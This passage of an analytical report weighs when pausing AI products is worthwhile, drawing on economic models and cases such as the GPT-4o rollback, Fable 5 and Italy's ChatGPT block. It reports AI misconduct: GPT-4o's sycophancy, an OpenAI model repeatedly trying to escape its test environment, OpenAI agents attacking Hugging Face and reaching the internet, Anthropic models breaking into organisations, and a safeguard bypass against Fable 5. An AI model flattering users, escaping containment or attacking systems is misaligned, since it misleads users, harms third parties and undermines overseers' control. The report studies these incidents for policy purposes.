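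The company should pause even though eleven in twelve alarms are false. In the example above, with q at 50% and r at zero, pausing is worthwhile whenever p is above about 1.5%. A manager who abandons the policy after several needless pauses may be making a mistake.

But if only one system in a thousand is faulty, the same alarm raises p to just 0.9%. The pause would then avoid about £0.9 million of harm at a cost of £1.6 million. Unless the possible harm is extreme, it makes sense to run a quick second check before pausing, since waiting a day for the result adds about £9,000 in expected harm here. If an independent test with the same accuracy also gives a warning, p rises to 7.5% and the pause is worth its cost.

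### Learning from use

Economists who study delay in AI disagree mainly about how people learn of its harms. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) responds to calls for a pause such as the 2023 open letter. Gans models a single planner who chooses how widely to adopt AI in each of two periods, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). Each unit of adoption brings a benefit b and, if AI proves harmful, a larger damage d. The planner initially believes that AI is harmful with probability μ.

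Gans assumes that harm comes to light only through use. If AI is harmful and the planner adopts it at level x in the first period, the chance of seeing the harm is also x. A quiet first period reduces the planner's worry to

μ × (1 − x) / (μ × (1 − x) + 1 − μ)

If the probability μ starts at 20%, a quiet period at half adoption lowers it to 11%, but one at one-tenth adoption lowers it only to 18%, so the planner learns little from using the technology cautiously.

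When the planner can reverse adoption, full adoption in the first period is worthwhile as long as

μ < (1 + δ) × b / (d + δ × b)

where δ is the weight the planner gives to the second period. (Gans's January 2024 manuscript prints a minus sign in the denominator, but the expected values in his proof give a plus.) With damage at ten times the benefit and δ at 0.9, the limit is about 17%. A planner who could learn nothing would stop at 10%, where expected damage equals the benefit. Between the two, AI is probably harmless, but the possible damage is large enough to make the first period a loss on average. The planner accepts that expected loss to find out whether AI is safe, and can switch it off if not.

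Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume instead that evidence of harm arrives with time, however many people use the technology. Gans calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning through use. His results describe first-period adoption relative to a planner who cannot learn at all:

| How the planner learns | If the planner can reverse adoption | If the planner cannot reverse adoption |
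|---|---|---|
| Through use | Faster | Slower for a planner who expects AI to be worthwhile; faster for a moderately pessimistic one |
| With time alone | No change | Slower for a planner who expects AI to be worthwhile; no change for a pessimistic one |

Both assumptions count against a pause under the rule above. If evidence arrives with time alone, r equals q and the review adds nothing. If evidence comes only from use, q is zero. With r at 50% and p at 10%, the pause then increases expected harm by £7.6 million, because a fault the company could have caught survives into six months of use. Neither Gans nor Acemoglu and Lensman consider the case that best supports a production pause, in which stopping improves the investigation.

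Some harms can be studied without keeping the system in use. The retailer can replay old conversations and count the wrong refunds, but a company could not replay a chatbot's effect on schools. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's work, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without releasing AI into the market. A developer that paused a product for a fortnight to study any of these would probably learn little.

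Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* recommends small-scale experiments, run while people can still limit the damage, over a pause in development. A partial pause can be such an experiment. If the retailer's staff approve every refund the agent proposes, the agent's decisions still produce evidence, but staff can stop wrong payments before they go out. The evidence would also be better than in normal use, because someone checks each decision.

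Gans acknowledges limits to what his model can support. He asks what a planner should aim for, not how firms behave, and he leaves out what one country can learn from adoption in another. He also assumes that signs of harm are never false alarms.

### Harm that nobody can undo

Gans's case for faster adoption weakens when the planner cannot reverse adoption. With the same numbers and μ = 10%, full adoption is best if the planner can reverse it. If the planner is stuck with the level reached in the first period, the best first step is half adoption, and full adoption makes sense only when μ is below about 5.5%.

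Acemoglu and Lensman look at the same problem across a whole economy. Each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that grows faster but may turn out to be disastrous. If the disaster comes, some sectors cannot switch back and keep suffering damage. A sector should adopt the new technology only when its immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being unable to switch back. That loss depends on how likely a disaster is to arrive now, how likely the sector is to be unable to switch back, and how much output and damage are then at stake.

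In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society becomes more confident that a new technology is safe as time passes without a disaster, so more sectors should adopt it, slowly at first and faster later. In their numerical example, the initial chance that a disaster is coming is 20%, the expected wait if it is coming is 20 years, and half of the adopting sectors cannot switch back. Full adoption should then take about 40 years. If the technology grows faster, full adoption should take almost 60 years, because they assume that the damage grows with the technology's abilities. If the damage is small relative to output, faster growth speeds up adoption instead.

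They stress that the parameters are very uncertain and that people might learn things from early use that their model leaves out. The 40-year figure is an illustration, not a schedule for AI. The argument is still relevant to a pause because it explains what makes delay valuable. If customers could drop a chatbot tomorrow without disruption or expense, a company could release it and stop it on the first bad sign. Stopping is much harder once hospitals have dismissed the staff who used to do the work, so the time to be cautious is before they depend on the system.

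Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine learning through use with learning through waiting. They propose a cap on how far a firm can scale up a technology in each period, which a regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. They prove that this cap gives the best guaranteed result whatever the firm privately knows, and however much more willing it is than society to take risks. In their model the scale of a technology can never go down, so the most a regulator can do is hold it where it is, much like the freeze in an error budget. The model therefore leaves out an option that some companies have, which is to switch a system off.

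Some harms happen all at once. Suppose that a faulty system has a one in 100,000 chance each day of causing a £100 billion catastrophe. The expected harm is still £1 million a day, so the rule gives the same result as in the earlier example. But use provides much less evidence about the fault. Even if the fault exists, there is a 99.8% chance that nothing happens in 180 days, and a rational observer who started at p = 10% would then be at 9.98%. The first clear sign of the fault could be the catastrophe itself, so r is close to zero and Gans's argument for learning through use fails. The case for pausing then depends entirely on whether reviewers have some other way to find the fault. The money figure also gets harder to defend as the harm grows, and many people would reject the calculation altogether for deaths on a large scale.

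### Who bears the harm

The rule adds up everyone's gains and losses, but a company deciding whether to pause may count only its own. If it expects to pay for a tenth of the harm, through refunds, lawsuits and lost business, the left side of the first example falls from £10.4 million to £1.04 million. The pause still costs £1.6 million, so the company keeps the system running. Acemoglu and Lensman likewise find that adoption is too fast when firms bear only part of the damage. They suggest taxes on use that differ by sector, or a ban in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

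Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, study products that people test first, then launch, and may later withdraw. The product is either good or bad for society, and evidence arrives as a noisy stream, so the model allows for false alarms. During testing, a planner should give up on the product if confidence in it falls below one level, and launch it if confidence rises above a higher level. After launch, the planner should withdraw the product if confidence falls to a third level between those two.

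Keeping a product on the market therefore takes less confidence than launching it, partly because withdrawal in this model is permanent and ends the learning that comes with use. In the earlier example, the benefit and the expected harm balance at p = 10%, and a planner whose only alternative was permanent withdrawal would keep the system running somewhat past that point. A company can return after a pause, so weaker evidence should be enough to start one. By the same reasoning, the standard for restarting should be closer to the standard for launch than to the level of doubt that started the pause. Henry and colleagues do not model a return to the market, so both points extend their argument.

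Without regulation, the firm in the model launches immediately and never withdraws its product, because it earns the same whether the product is good or bad. This assumption is meant for products whose faults consumers cannot easily recognise. It is too pessimistic for the retailer, which loses its own money on every wrong refund, but it fits a system that harms people who are not its customers.

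Making the firm pay for harm can correct this, though not always well. A firm that pays for all the harm but collects only part of the benefit withdraws its product too early and tests too little. Henry and colleagues therefore recommend liability when a good product brings little benefit beyond the firm's own earnings. When the wider benefit is large, they prefer no liability and lenient rules for approval and withdrawal. A law that punished every harm from a medical AI system but ignored the patients the system helped could cause needless pauses.

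A right to re-examine a product can also be harmful when stopping is expensive. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, work out when a regulator should promise in advance not to re-examine activities such as company mergers, which are costly to undo and whose effects become clear only after they go ahead. For a pause, the corresponding cost is that of restarting the system. In the first example this is £200,000, and it would have to exceed £9 million before leaving the system running became the better choice.

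### Why a pause needs a planned review

If q and r are both zero, the rule reduces to p × h > b + C/T. With the earlier numbers, a 14-day pause beats continuous use when p is above 11.4%. But pausing for two weeks, learning nothing and restarting is never the best choice, because the expected harm and the benefit are the same on the day of the restart as they were before the pause. If the expected harm is larger than the benefit, the company should leave the system off, and if it is smaller, the company should not have stopped.

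Waiting might bring new information even if nobody investigates, but two weeks is very short for that. At the rate of learning in Acemoglu and Lensman's example, 20 years without a disaster lowers its probability from 20% to about 8%, while two weeks lowers it to 19.97%. Their example concerns an economy-wide disaster. A fault in a single product could come to light much sooner, but usually because somebody is looking for it.

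A pause may still be worthwhile if the danger is temporary, such as an attack through a flaw in another company's software that the company will fix within days. It may also be worthwhile if others use the time to make the technology safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for this by assuming that a dangerous technology can become safe at some rate while people work on protections, and more slowly if it is already widely used. A company that pauses for this reason should be able to say who is building the protection and when it will be ready.

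Koh and Sanguanmoo judged in June 2026 that the 2023 letter's call for a pause looked premature in hindsight, because more powerful models had not caused significant harm and scaling had taught people a great deal. The following month, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack weakens their argument about harm, though it does not prove that a pause in 2023 would have helped.

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026), a different economist from Gans, shows why it matters how the time is used when a company slows the development of new models. His model separates the risk that builds up every month a capable model is in use from the risk that comes with each step to a stronger one. Slower research prolongs exposure to the first risk and leaves the second unchanged, although it gives safety researchers more time before each step. He also considers keeping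 the pace of research the same and moving computing power from customers to safety work.

In a scenario where full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, Gan finds that moving this computing power early cuts the chance to 51%. Customers lose the equivalent of 11.5% of the services they would have had during the period. These percentages depend on the judgments used to build the scenario and are not forecasts. A production pause also takes services from customers, but it improves safety in Gan's sense only if the company uses the freed computing power and staff to work on the problem.

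A planned review also gives the company a way to decide how long to continue. One more day off is worthwhile if

p × h × (1 + L × the daily gain in q − r) > b

If p is 10%, any progress justifies another day, but if p is 1%, each extra day has to raise the chance of success by more than five percentage points. That is hard to achieve once reviewers have run the obvious tests. By then p will usually have changed too. Reviewers who have searched well and found nothing should lower their estimate of p, which can justify a restart even though nobody has found a fault to fix.

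## What has happened when AI products in public use were stopped?

Companies have stopped AI products for periods ranging from one day to most of a year, and some never came back. Most of the evidence dates from before 2026, and some of it concerns driverless cars. Microsoft's Recall is the only system in the table that its maker stopped before releasing it to the public.

| System | What stopped | How long | What changed |
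|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | One update; users went back to the previous version | That update never returned | Stricter checks before later updates |
| Gemini, February 2024 | Images of people | Six months | A new image model, with limits on requests |
| Apple's news summaries, January 2025 | AI summaries of news and entertainment alerts | About eight months | Users choose the feature and see a warning |
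| Grok, July 2025 | Written replies on the social network X | A few days | Repaired instructions |
| Recall, June 2024 | The launch itself (a release hold) | Ten months | Off by default, with encrypted storage |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | All access, worldwide | 19 days | A stricter filter |
| ChatGPT in Italy, March 2023 | All access from Italy | Four weeks | Age checks and a way to refuse use of one's data |
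| Uber's test cars, March 2018 | Self-driving on public roads | Nine months | Slower speeds, two staff per car, one small area |
| Cruise's taxis, October 2023 | All rides without a human driver | Permanent | Supervised driving only, then closure |

### Faults that users could see

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon shared conversations in which it praised foolish business ideas and congratulated people on stopping their medication. The fault was sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI edited the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

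OpenAI explained the failure on 2 May. During training it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to rate agreeable answers highly. The new reward weakened an older one that had limited flattery. Automated tests and a trial with a small share of users had both gone well. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and relied on the test and trial results.

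The company then changed its launch checks. It said it would treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch even when the measurements looked good. It also promised to give testers' impressions more weight, add tests for sycophancy, and let volunteers try some updates first. These changes apply to every later update, so they may matter more than the rollback.

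OpenAI rolled back the GPT-4o update quickly because it had a recent version to return to, and nobody lost access to ChatGPT. But the rollback removed only what the update had added. In OpenAI's tests in August 2025, GPT-4o was still much more sycophantic than its successor, GPT-5. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o that month, but so many users objected that it restored the model for paying customers within days.

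Google's suspension of a Gemini feature a year earlier began as quickly but lasted far longer. In February 2024, three weeks after Google added image-making to the chatbot, users found that it would draw Nazi-era German soldiers as Black or Asian people. It also refused some ordinary requests for images of white people. On 22 February, Google switched off images of people and left the rest of the image tool running. The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice-president, said that Google had tuned the tool to show a range of people without allowing for requests where a range made no sense, and that the model had become more cautious than the company intended.

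Demis Hassabis, who leads Google's AI laboratory, expected the feature to return within weeks. Google brought it back at the end of August on a new model, at first only for paying subscribers writing in English. It still barred lifelike images of identifiable people and any images of children. No scandal on the same scale followed. The stop lasted six months even though Google thought it knew the cause within a day, so a company that quickly identifies a fault may still need months to fix it.

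In December 2024, Apple's AI software condensed several BBC alerts into a false claim that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering an insurance executive, had shot himself. The BBC complained, and in January 2025 Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps but kept them for messages and email. The suspended summaries returned in September 2025 as an option, and the fix was mostly a warning that summarising may change a headline's meaning. This reduced the chance that a reader would trust a wrong summary, but Apple did not claim to have ended the errors.

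A fault in Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, came back after a repair made without stopping the chatbot. In May 2025 Grok began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to its instructions and promised tighter review. Eight weeks later another change led Grok to praise Hitler on X. This time xAI stopped the written replies, deleted posts, and removed the instructions responsible, which had encouraged Grok to echo the tone of users' posts. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok after people used it to make sexualised images of real women. Both restored access within about three weeks, after promises of new safeguards.

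Microsoft had an easier decision with Recall because nobody depended on it yet. Recall regularly takes screenshots on a Windows computer so that the user can search them later. Microsoft planned to ship it on new laptops on 18 June 2024. Security researchers who tried early copies found that it kept the text from the screenshots in an unencrypted database, which malicious software on the computer could read. Microsoft promised encryption and made the feature optional. Days before the launch, it removed Recall from the new laptops and decided to release it to volunteer testers first, who did not get it until November.

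Microsoft released Recall to the public in April 2025. It stored its data in an isolated part of the computer and had a filter meant to skip passwords and card numbers, though journalists had found during testing that the filter missed some card numbers. In May the messaging service Signal changed its Windows app to keep Recall from capturing conversations. Microsoft had fixed the worst security flaw during the ten-month hold, but that could not satisfy people who objected to the feature itself.

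### Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 a US government order cut off all customers' access to a frontier model. Anthropic had released two versions of the model on 9 June. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later the government applied export controls to both. According to Market Realist's *Why Was ‘Fable 5’ Banned?* (2026), the directive cited national security and barred foreign nationals inside and outside the country, including Anthropic employees, from using either version.

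The government's order did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the company suspended both models for all users. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A developer that could verify its customers' nationality could have complied with a much narrower pause. Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout.

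A report from researchers at Amazon triggered the recall. They had found a way to prompt Fable 5 so that it bypassed its safeguards and identified several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic disputed that this justified a recall. It reported that in its tests weaker models, including an openly available Chinese one, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration. These results come from a company that was losing business, but the weaker models are widely available, so outsiders could repeat the comparison.

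During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks suspicious ones. It blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and the blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic reports that they considered both extraordinarily strong. The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day.

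Anthropic acknowledged that the repair, a new classifier, blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* reports that when the benchmark group BridgeMind reran its tests, Fable 5's debugging score fell from 86.2 to 25.9 because many tasks now went to the older model. Nobody had independently verified those results. If they are even roughly right, customers got back a product that was much worse at debugging.

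The stop probably didn't prevent much harm. If Anthropic's comparison is correct, anyone who wanted the same help could have got it from a weaker model during those 19 days. Anthropic could also have trained the classifier while the model was running, as companies do with most filters. The security teams that used the models lost access to them. Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic's powerful Fable model* reports warnings from cybersecurity experts that the restriction could backfire because defenders use the same tools as attackers.

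The government's case is stronger if one considers what it knew on the first day. A bypass that unlocks one minor task can look much like the first sign of one that unlocks everything, and sorting them out took two weeks. Anthropic has since proposed, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, to grade each bypass on four questions:

- How far does it take the user beyond existing tools?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
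- How much effort does it take to turn it into a working attack?
- How easily can other people obtain it?

Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on the first question. A scale like this could have given both sides a basis for a smaller measure than a worldwide shutdown, as long as someone other than the developer did the grading.

The classifier blocked one bypass, but Anthropic expects people to find more and thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to them. A rule requiring a shutdown for every new bypass would therefore stop the product repeatedly.

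### Driverless cars

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber stopped self-driving tests in every city the day it learned of the death, and Arizona's governor suspended the company's permission to test there a week later. The cars carried a human operator and had been giving rides to some Uber customers.

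Federal investigators found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The car's factory-fitted emergency braking was off in self-driving mode. The operator had been looking at a phone.

Uber resumed testing its self-driving cars in stages, starting in December 2018 on a short loop of roads in Pittsburgh. The cars drove at up to 25 miles an hour, in daylight on weekdays, with two employees in front and the cars' factory-installed automatic braking switched on. Each limit removed a condition that had contributed to the death or would make another crash worse. Uber relied on its own review and the investigators' preliminary findings, because the investigators did not publish their final conclusions until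 November 2019. It sold the self-driving business in 2020 without having returned to its earlier scale of testing.

Cruise, which belonged to General Motors, was running driverless taxis in 2023. On 2 October, in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) as it tried to pull over. California's motor-vehicle regulator suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented information about them. Two days later Cruise halted driverless rides across the country.

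In early November Cruise recalled 950 cars for a software change that would keep them still after a similar collision. Cruise therefore had a fix for the fault that caused the dragging within about five weeks, but it never again carried passengers without a human driver. The regulator had lost confidence in the company, its chief executive then left, and in 2024 it got only as far as supervised driving in a few cities. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service that December, citing the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition.

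### Systems that never came back

Two studies have looked at automated systems that their operators abandoned. In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Moharana and colleagues (2024) define abandonment as a decision to stop developing, deploying or using a system because of the harm it does or might do. They searched the research literature, the web and three databases of AI incidents, and consulted campaigners and academics. They then chose 40 systems that critics wanted abandoned and built a timeline for each from news reports, court papers and other public documents. By the time they wrote, operators had abandoned 24 of the 40 in at least one place.

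Those timelines had much in common. Somebody discovers the system or its harm, critics gather evidence and publicise it, the operator responds and then decides whether to repair the system or abandon it, and a last stage covers what happens afterwards. Stages may repeat or be skipped. Operators often responded first with denial. When an Instagram user described harmful advice from Tessa, a chatbot run by the US National Eating Disorders Association, an executive there accused her of lying and then retracted the accusation. The association took the chatbot down.

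Most of the abandonments were voluntary. Twitter dropped software that cropped users' photographs after complaints that it favoured white faces. Oregon's human services department had been trialling a tool for screening child-welfare calls for four years, but gave it up two weeks after the Associated Press reported on the risk of racial bias. Stopping a system through the courts took much longer. In Arkansas, people on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, waited three years for the end of a system that had cut their home-care hours. A similar case in Idaho took 2,000 hours of lawyers' time and cost more than $40,000 for experts.

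Consumer products were stopped faster than systems officials use to make decisions about other people, who may not know the system exists. Pittsburgh tested predictive policing for more than a year before the public heard of it. Chatbots were also easier to drop than systems an agency had built its work around. After the Arkansas ruling, officials scrambled to find another way to allocate care. Planning a substitute in advance would have prevented this.

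Stopping a system often did not undo the harm it had caused. In most cases where a system had been in use, Johnson and colleagues found no sign that the operator had reconsidered its past decisions, such as rejected job applications. Britain was an exception in 2020, when exam boards withdrew grades that an algorithm had adjusted and used teachers' assessments instead. Some systems also reappeared under other names. PredPol, a company that sold crime forecasts to police departments, renamed itself Geolitica a month after Los Angeles stopped using its product, and it kept other cities as customers. One of the 24 abandoned systems, the chatbot Lee-Luda, was arguably paused. The South Korean start-up ScatterLab disabled it in 2021 after it made abusive remarks about minorities, and launched a rebuilt version the following year.

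*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) examines why government agencies pause or cancel software that helps or replaces officials in making decisions. The project began with a broad search, then looked closely at cancelled systems in fraud detection, policing and child welfare (Civic Tech Field Guide, *Automating Public Services*). Carnegie UK's *New government technologies need more scrutiny* (2022) reports a total of 61 cancelled projects across Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United States and Europe. The reasons included doubts about whether the systems worked, legal challenges, and criticism from campaigners and the press. An agency that cancels a system because it does not work would lose little by pausing it first.

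Neither study can show how likely it is that a paused system will not return. Johnson and colleagues chose cases for their variety and the amount of public information about them, so the figure of 24 out of 40 applies only to those cases. Redden and colleagues looked for systems that had already stopped, so they did not count those that stayed in use despite similar complaints.

### Italy's block of ChatGPT

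The cases so far show only what companies did. The best evidence of what users lost comes from Italy's block of ChatGPT, because the regulator stopped the service suddenly, for reasons unrelated to how much people were gaining from it, while neighbouring countries kept it.

OpenAI briefly took ChatGPT offline in March 2023 after a fault exposed some users' information to others. The Italian data protection authority then ordered the company to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. According to ITPro's *Italy’s ChatGPT ban branded an “overreaction” by experts*, the authority's main objections were that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much data to train its models and did not check users' ages. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT throughout Italy. The block lasted from 31 March to 28 April, when OpenAI met the authority's demands (*Unpopular Policies, Ineffective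 Bans*, 2024).

Economists studied the episode by comparing changes in Italy with changes over the same days in similar countries. Anything that affected all of them, such as the approach of Easter, should cancel out. The first such study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), followed about 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Among Italians who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a finished release of their software fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered.

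The 50% figure received more attention than it deserves. Only about 24 in 1,000 of these users published a release on a given day, and fewer than 1,000 of those in the sample were Italian. The drop therefore means that about a dozen fewer people published a release each day, and with the margin of error it could be anywhere from roughly 10% to 90%. The same users' total activity did not fall measurably, nor did the output of Italians without a listed organisation.

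Kreitmeir and Raschky found better evidence that people evaded the block. On the first working day, Google searches in Italy for virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on a 100-point index. Use of hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals its users' locations, was about 9% higher over the week. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that programmers lost time finding a way around the block and then worked as before.

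*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) replaced their first paper and reached a different result. It covered more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison, and looked at four working days on each side of the block. Overall output did not change significantly, except that Italians became less likely to close an issue (a reported bug or request). The daily chance of doing so fell by about a third from a low base.

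Less experienced users, whose accounts dated from 2017 or later, became about 10% more likely to produce any output in the first two working days of the block, and project owners accepted more of their changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving beginners code whose faults they could not spot, though it may have distracted them instead. The estimate for output is statistically weak, and the effect soon shrank. Programmers could also still use GitHub Copilot, a specialised coding assistant that was not blocked.

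*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) covered a longer period and found the opposite for beginners. It compared 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal over the eight weeks before Italy's block, the four weeks it lasted and the four weeks after. Losing ChatGPT reduced a combined count of new projects, code changes and proposed changes by 6.4%, with the largest drop among less experienced users. Use of programming languages new to the developer fell by 8.4%. When access returned, activities such as reviewing other people's code and joining discussions rose by 9.6%.

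The two results can both be true if beginners managed well for a few days and then got stuck on problems they would have taken to ChatGPT. The 6.4% is the better guide to the effect of a real production pause, because four weeks is closer to how long one would last. But it measures activity, and programmers who make fewer changes may make better ones. The average also includes people who never used ChatGPT or who evaded the block, so the loss was probably larger for those who relied on ChatGPT and obeyed the block.

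Financial markets also reacted to Italy's block of ChatGPT. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, sorted listed Italian companies by how much of their industry's work ChatGPT could do or assist. The most exposed companies lost about 9% of their market value during the block compared with similar European firms, and smaller and younger firms lost more. Two other measures of exposure, based on investors' searches and on how often companies mentioned AI to them, gave losses of 6.8% and 8.7%.

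Work lost during four weeks without ChatGPT can hardly explain a 9% fall in a company's value. Bertomeu and colleagues found no notable recovery in the two months after ChatGPT returned, and suggest that investors feared further regulation in Italy. The fall is therefore better evidence of the effect of an unexpected government order than of the cost of a temporary stop. The Italian stock market as a whole did not move significantly, perhaps because the block protected some large firms from new competitors.

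The effect on information is easier to interpret. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared analysts based in Italy with foreign analysts who covered the same companies, so changes at the companies themselves could not explain the difference. During the block, reports by the analysts in Italy showed fewer signs of AI-written text. These analysts also issued fewer and less accurate earnings forecasts. The gap between the prices at which investors could buy and sell Italian shares widened, which usually means that traders are less sure what a share is worth.

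In an article from his university (WashU, 2023), Bertomeu criticised the Italian authority for acting without doing a cost-benefit analysis or consulting the people affected. His data cover only the costs. None of these studies tried to value what Italians gained from the age checks or the right to keep their data out of training, both of which OpenAI introduced within a month of the order.

A stop would probably affect users differently today. In March 2023 ChatGPT was four months old and few firms had reorganised their work around it. Users now have more to lose from a stop, but they also have more rival products to switch to. They can get around a block in one country with a virtual private network, but when the developer stops the model everywhere, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, they can only wait or switch to another product.

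### What the public record misses

Nearly all of these stops became known because the harm was already public. Users can easily post flattering answers and absurd pictures online, and police respond to crashes. A company that finds a fault through its own monitoring and restores the previous version within an hour has little reason to announce it. The public record therefore probably overrepresents late stops, which makes companies look slower than they are.

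The public record also leaves out most false alarms. Suppose companies paused 100 products, found a real fault in 20 of them, and the press covered only those 20. Every pause on record would then look justified, though 80 of them had found nothing. The harm from needless pauses is a large part of the case against pausing, and we can't measure it from public cases. Fable 5 is unusual because the dispute over whether the alarm was serious was public.

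Harm to people who do not know a system is judging them is missing for a different reason. Johnson and colleagues relied on public documents and searched in English, and they noticed that complaints settled in private were less likely to change anything. They also suspect that some operators had unstated motives, such as pressure from shareholders or poor financial forecasts. A company may announce a safety pause for a product that was already losing money, and Cruise closed for both safety and financial reasons.

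None of the product cases includes a comparison with a similar system that kept running. Google might have fixed Gemini's image generation just as fast with the feature on, so nobody can tell how much the six-month stop contributed. Italy's block had a control group, but economists used it to measure what people lost because of the block.

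## What happened when OpenAI and Anthropic paused in 2026?

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed at least ten pauses in their own work. Customers kept every model they already had, so the pauses are weak evidence about switching off a system the public relies on. They are better evidence about whether a developer notices trouble in time and how it uses the time a pause provides.

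| What stopped | Trigger | Length | What changed | Who confirmed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: staff use of a long-horizon model | It kept trying to get past the limits of its test environment | Unclear; disclosed 20 July | OpenAI says it addressed the faults | OpenAI |
| OpenAI: research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use internet tools | The attack on Hugging Face | From July, ending run by run | Stronger isolation | OpenAI |
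| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on new models meant for release | The attack, and signs that the Astra model was dangerous | Two weeks, over by 18 August | Wider monitoring, tighter networks | OpenAI |
| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | Until 28 August | Stricter rules for the training environment | OpenAI |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning and internal inference of frontier models | A research model reached the internet | 20 September to 1 October | Offline training, repaired flaws | OpenAI; no outsider had verified the repairs |
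| OpenAI: public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal safety tests | Open-ended, from late September | Nothing reported | The Wall Street Journal, through Reuters |
| Anthropic: external cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Came after its models broke into three organisations during tests | Several weeks; disclosed 31 August | Further alignment and security work | Anthropic |
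| Anthropic: pretraining of the next Claude model | None; a precaution | November to January at least | Staff moved to safety, restricted computing clusters | Anthropic |
| Anthropic: general release of new frontier models | Safeguards needed time to keep up | Open-ended; announced 30 November | Too early to tell | Anthropic |
| Anthropic: use of a new frontier model to improve the next one | The end of training | 14 days for each model | Time to study the model first | Anthropic |

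In nine of the ten rows, the main evidence that the stop happened is the company's own statement. Newspapers covered most of the announcements, but several reports based on the same company post count as one source.

### OpenAI's July and August stops

OpenAI disclosed on 20 July that it had halted internal use of a long-horizon model, which can keep working at a task through many attempts. Earlier models stopped when they reached the limits of their test environment, but OpenAI found that this one often kept trying to get past them. Staff use counts as production, so this was a production pause, although it affected nobody outside the company.

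On the same day, OpenAI worked out that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI began containing the agents a week after the attack ended, so a pause could protect only future targets.

OpenAI then paused research runs in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It soon restored a narrower and more secure way of running code. It moved the remaining work into better-protected environments, prioritizing safety and alignment research.

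OpenAI left its public products running, and its tests suggest that this was reasonable. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company retrospectively tested its July safeguards and believed those on its public products would have prevented the attack. If that is right, the models in the laboratory had weaker protection than the ones customers used, and shutting down ChatGPT would have stopped the better-protected system.

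The two-week pause in reinforcement learning covered the latest models intended for release. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI "would pause" this training, as if the pause had not yet begun. But OpenAI's post that day described the pause in the past tense, with smaller-scale training already under way. The two weeks must have fallen between 20 July and 18 August. OpenAI later pointed out that the pause had not halted all its research.

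The attack was only one of the triggers. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. A model at that level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI paused the Astra work that did not meet its stricter security rules, and much of that work was still paused on 18 August.

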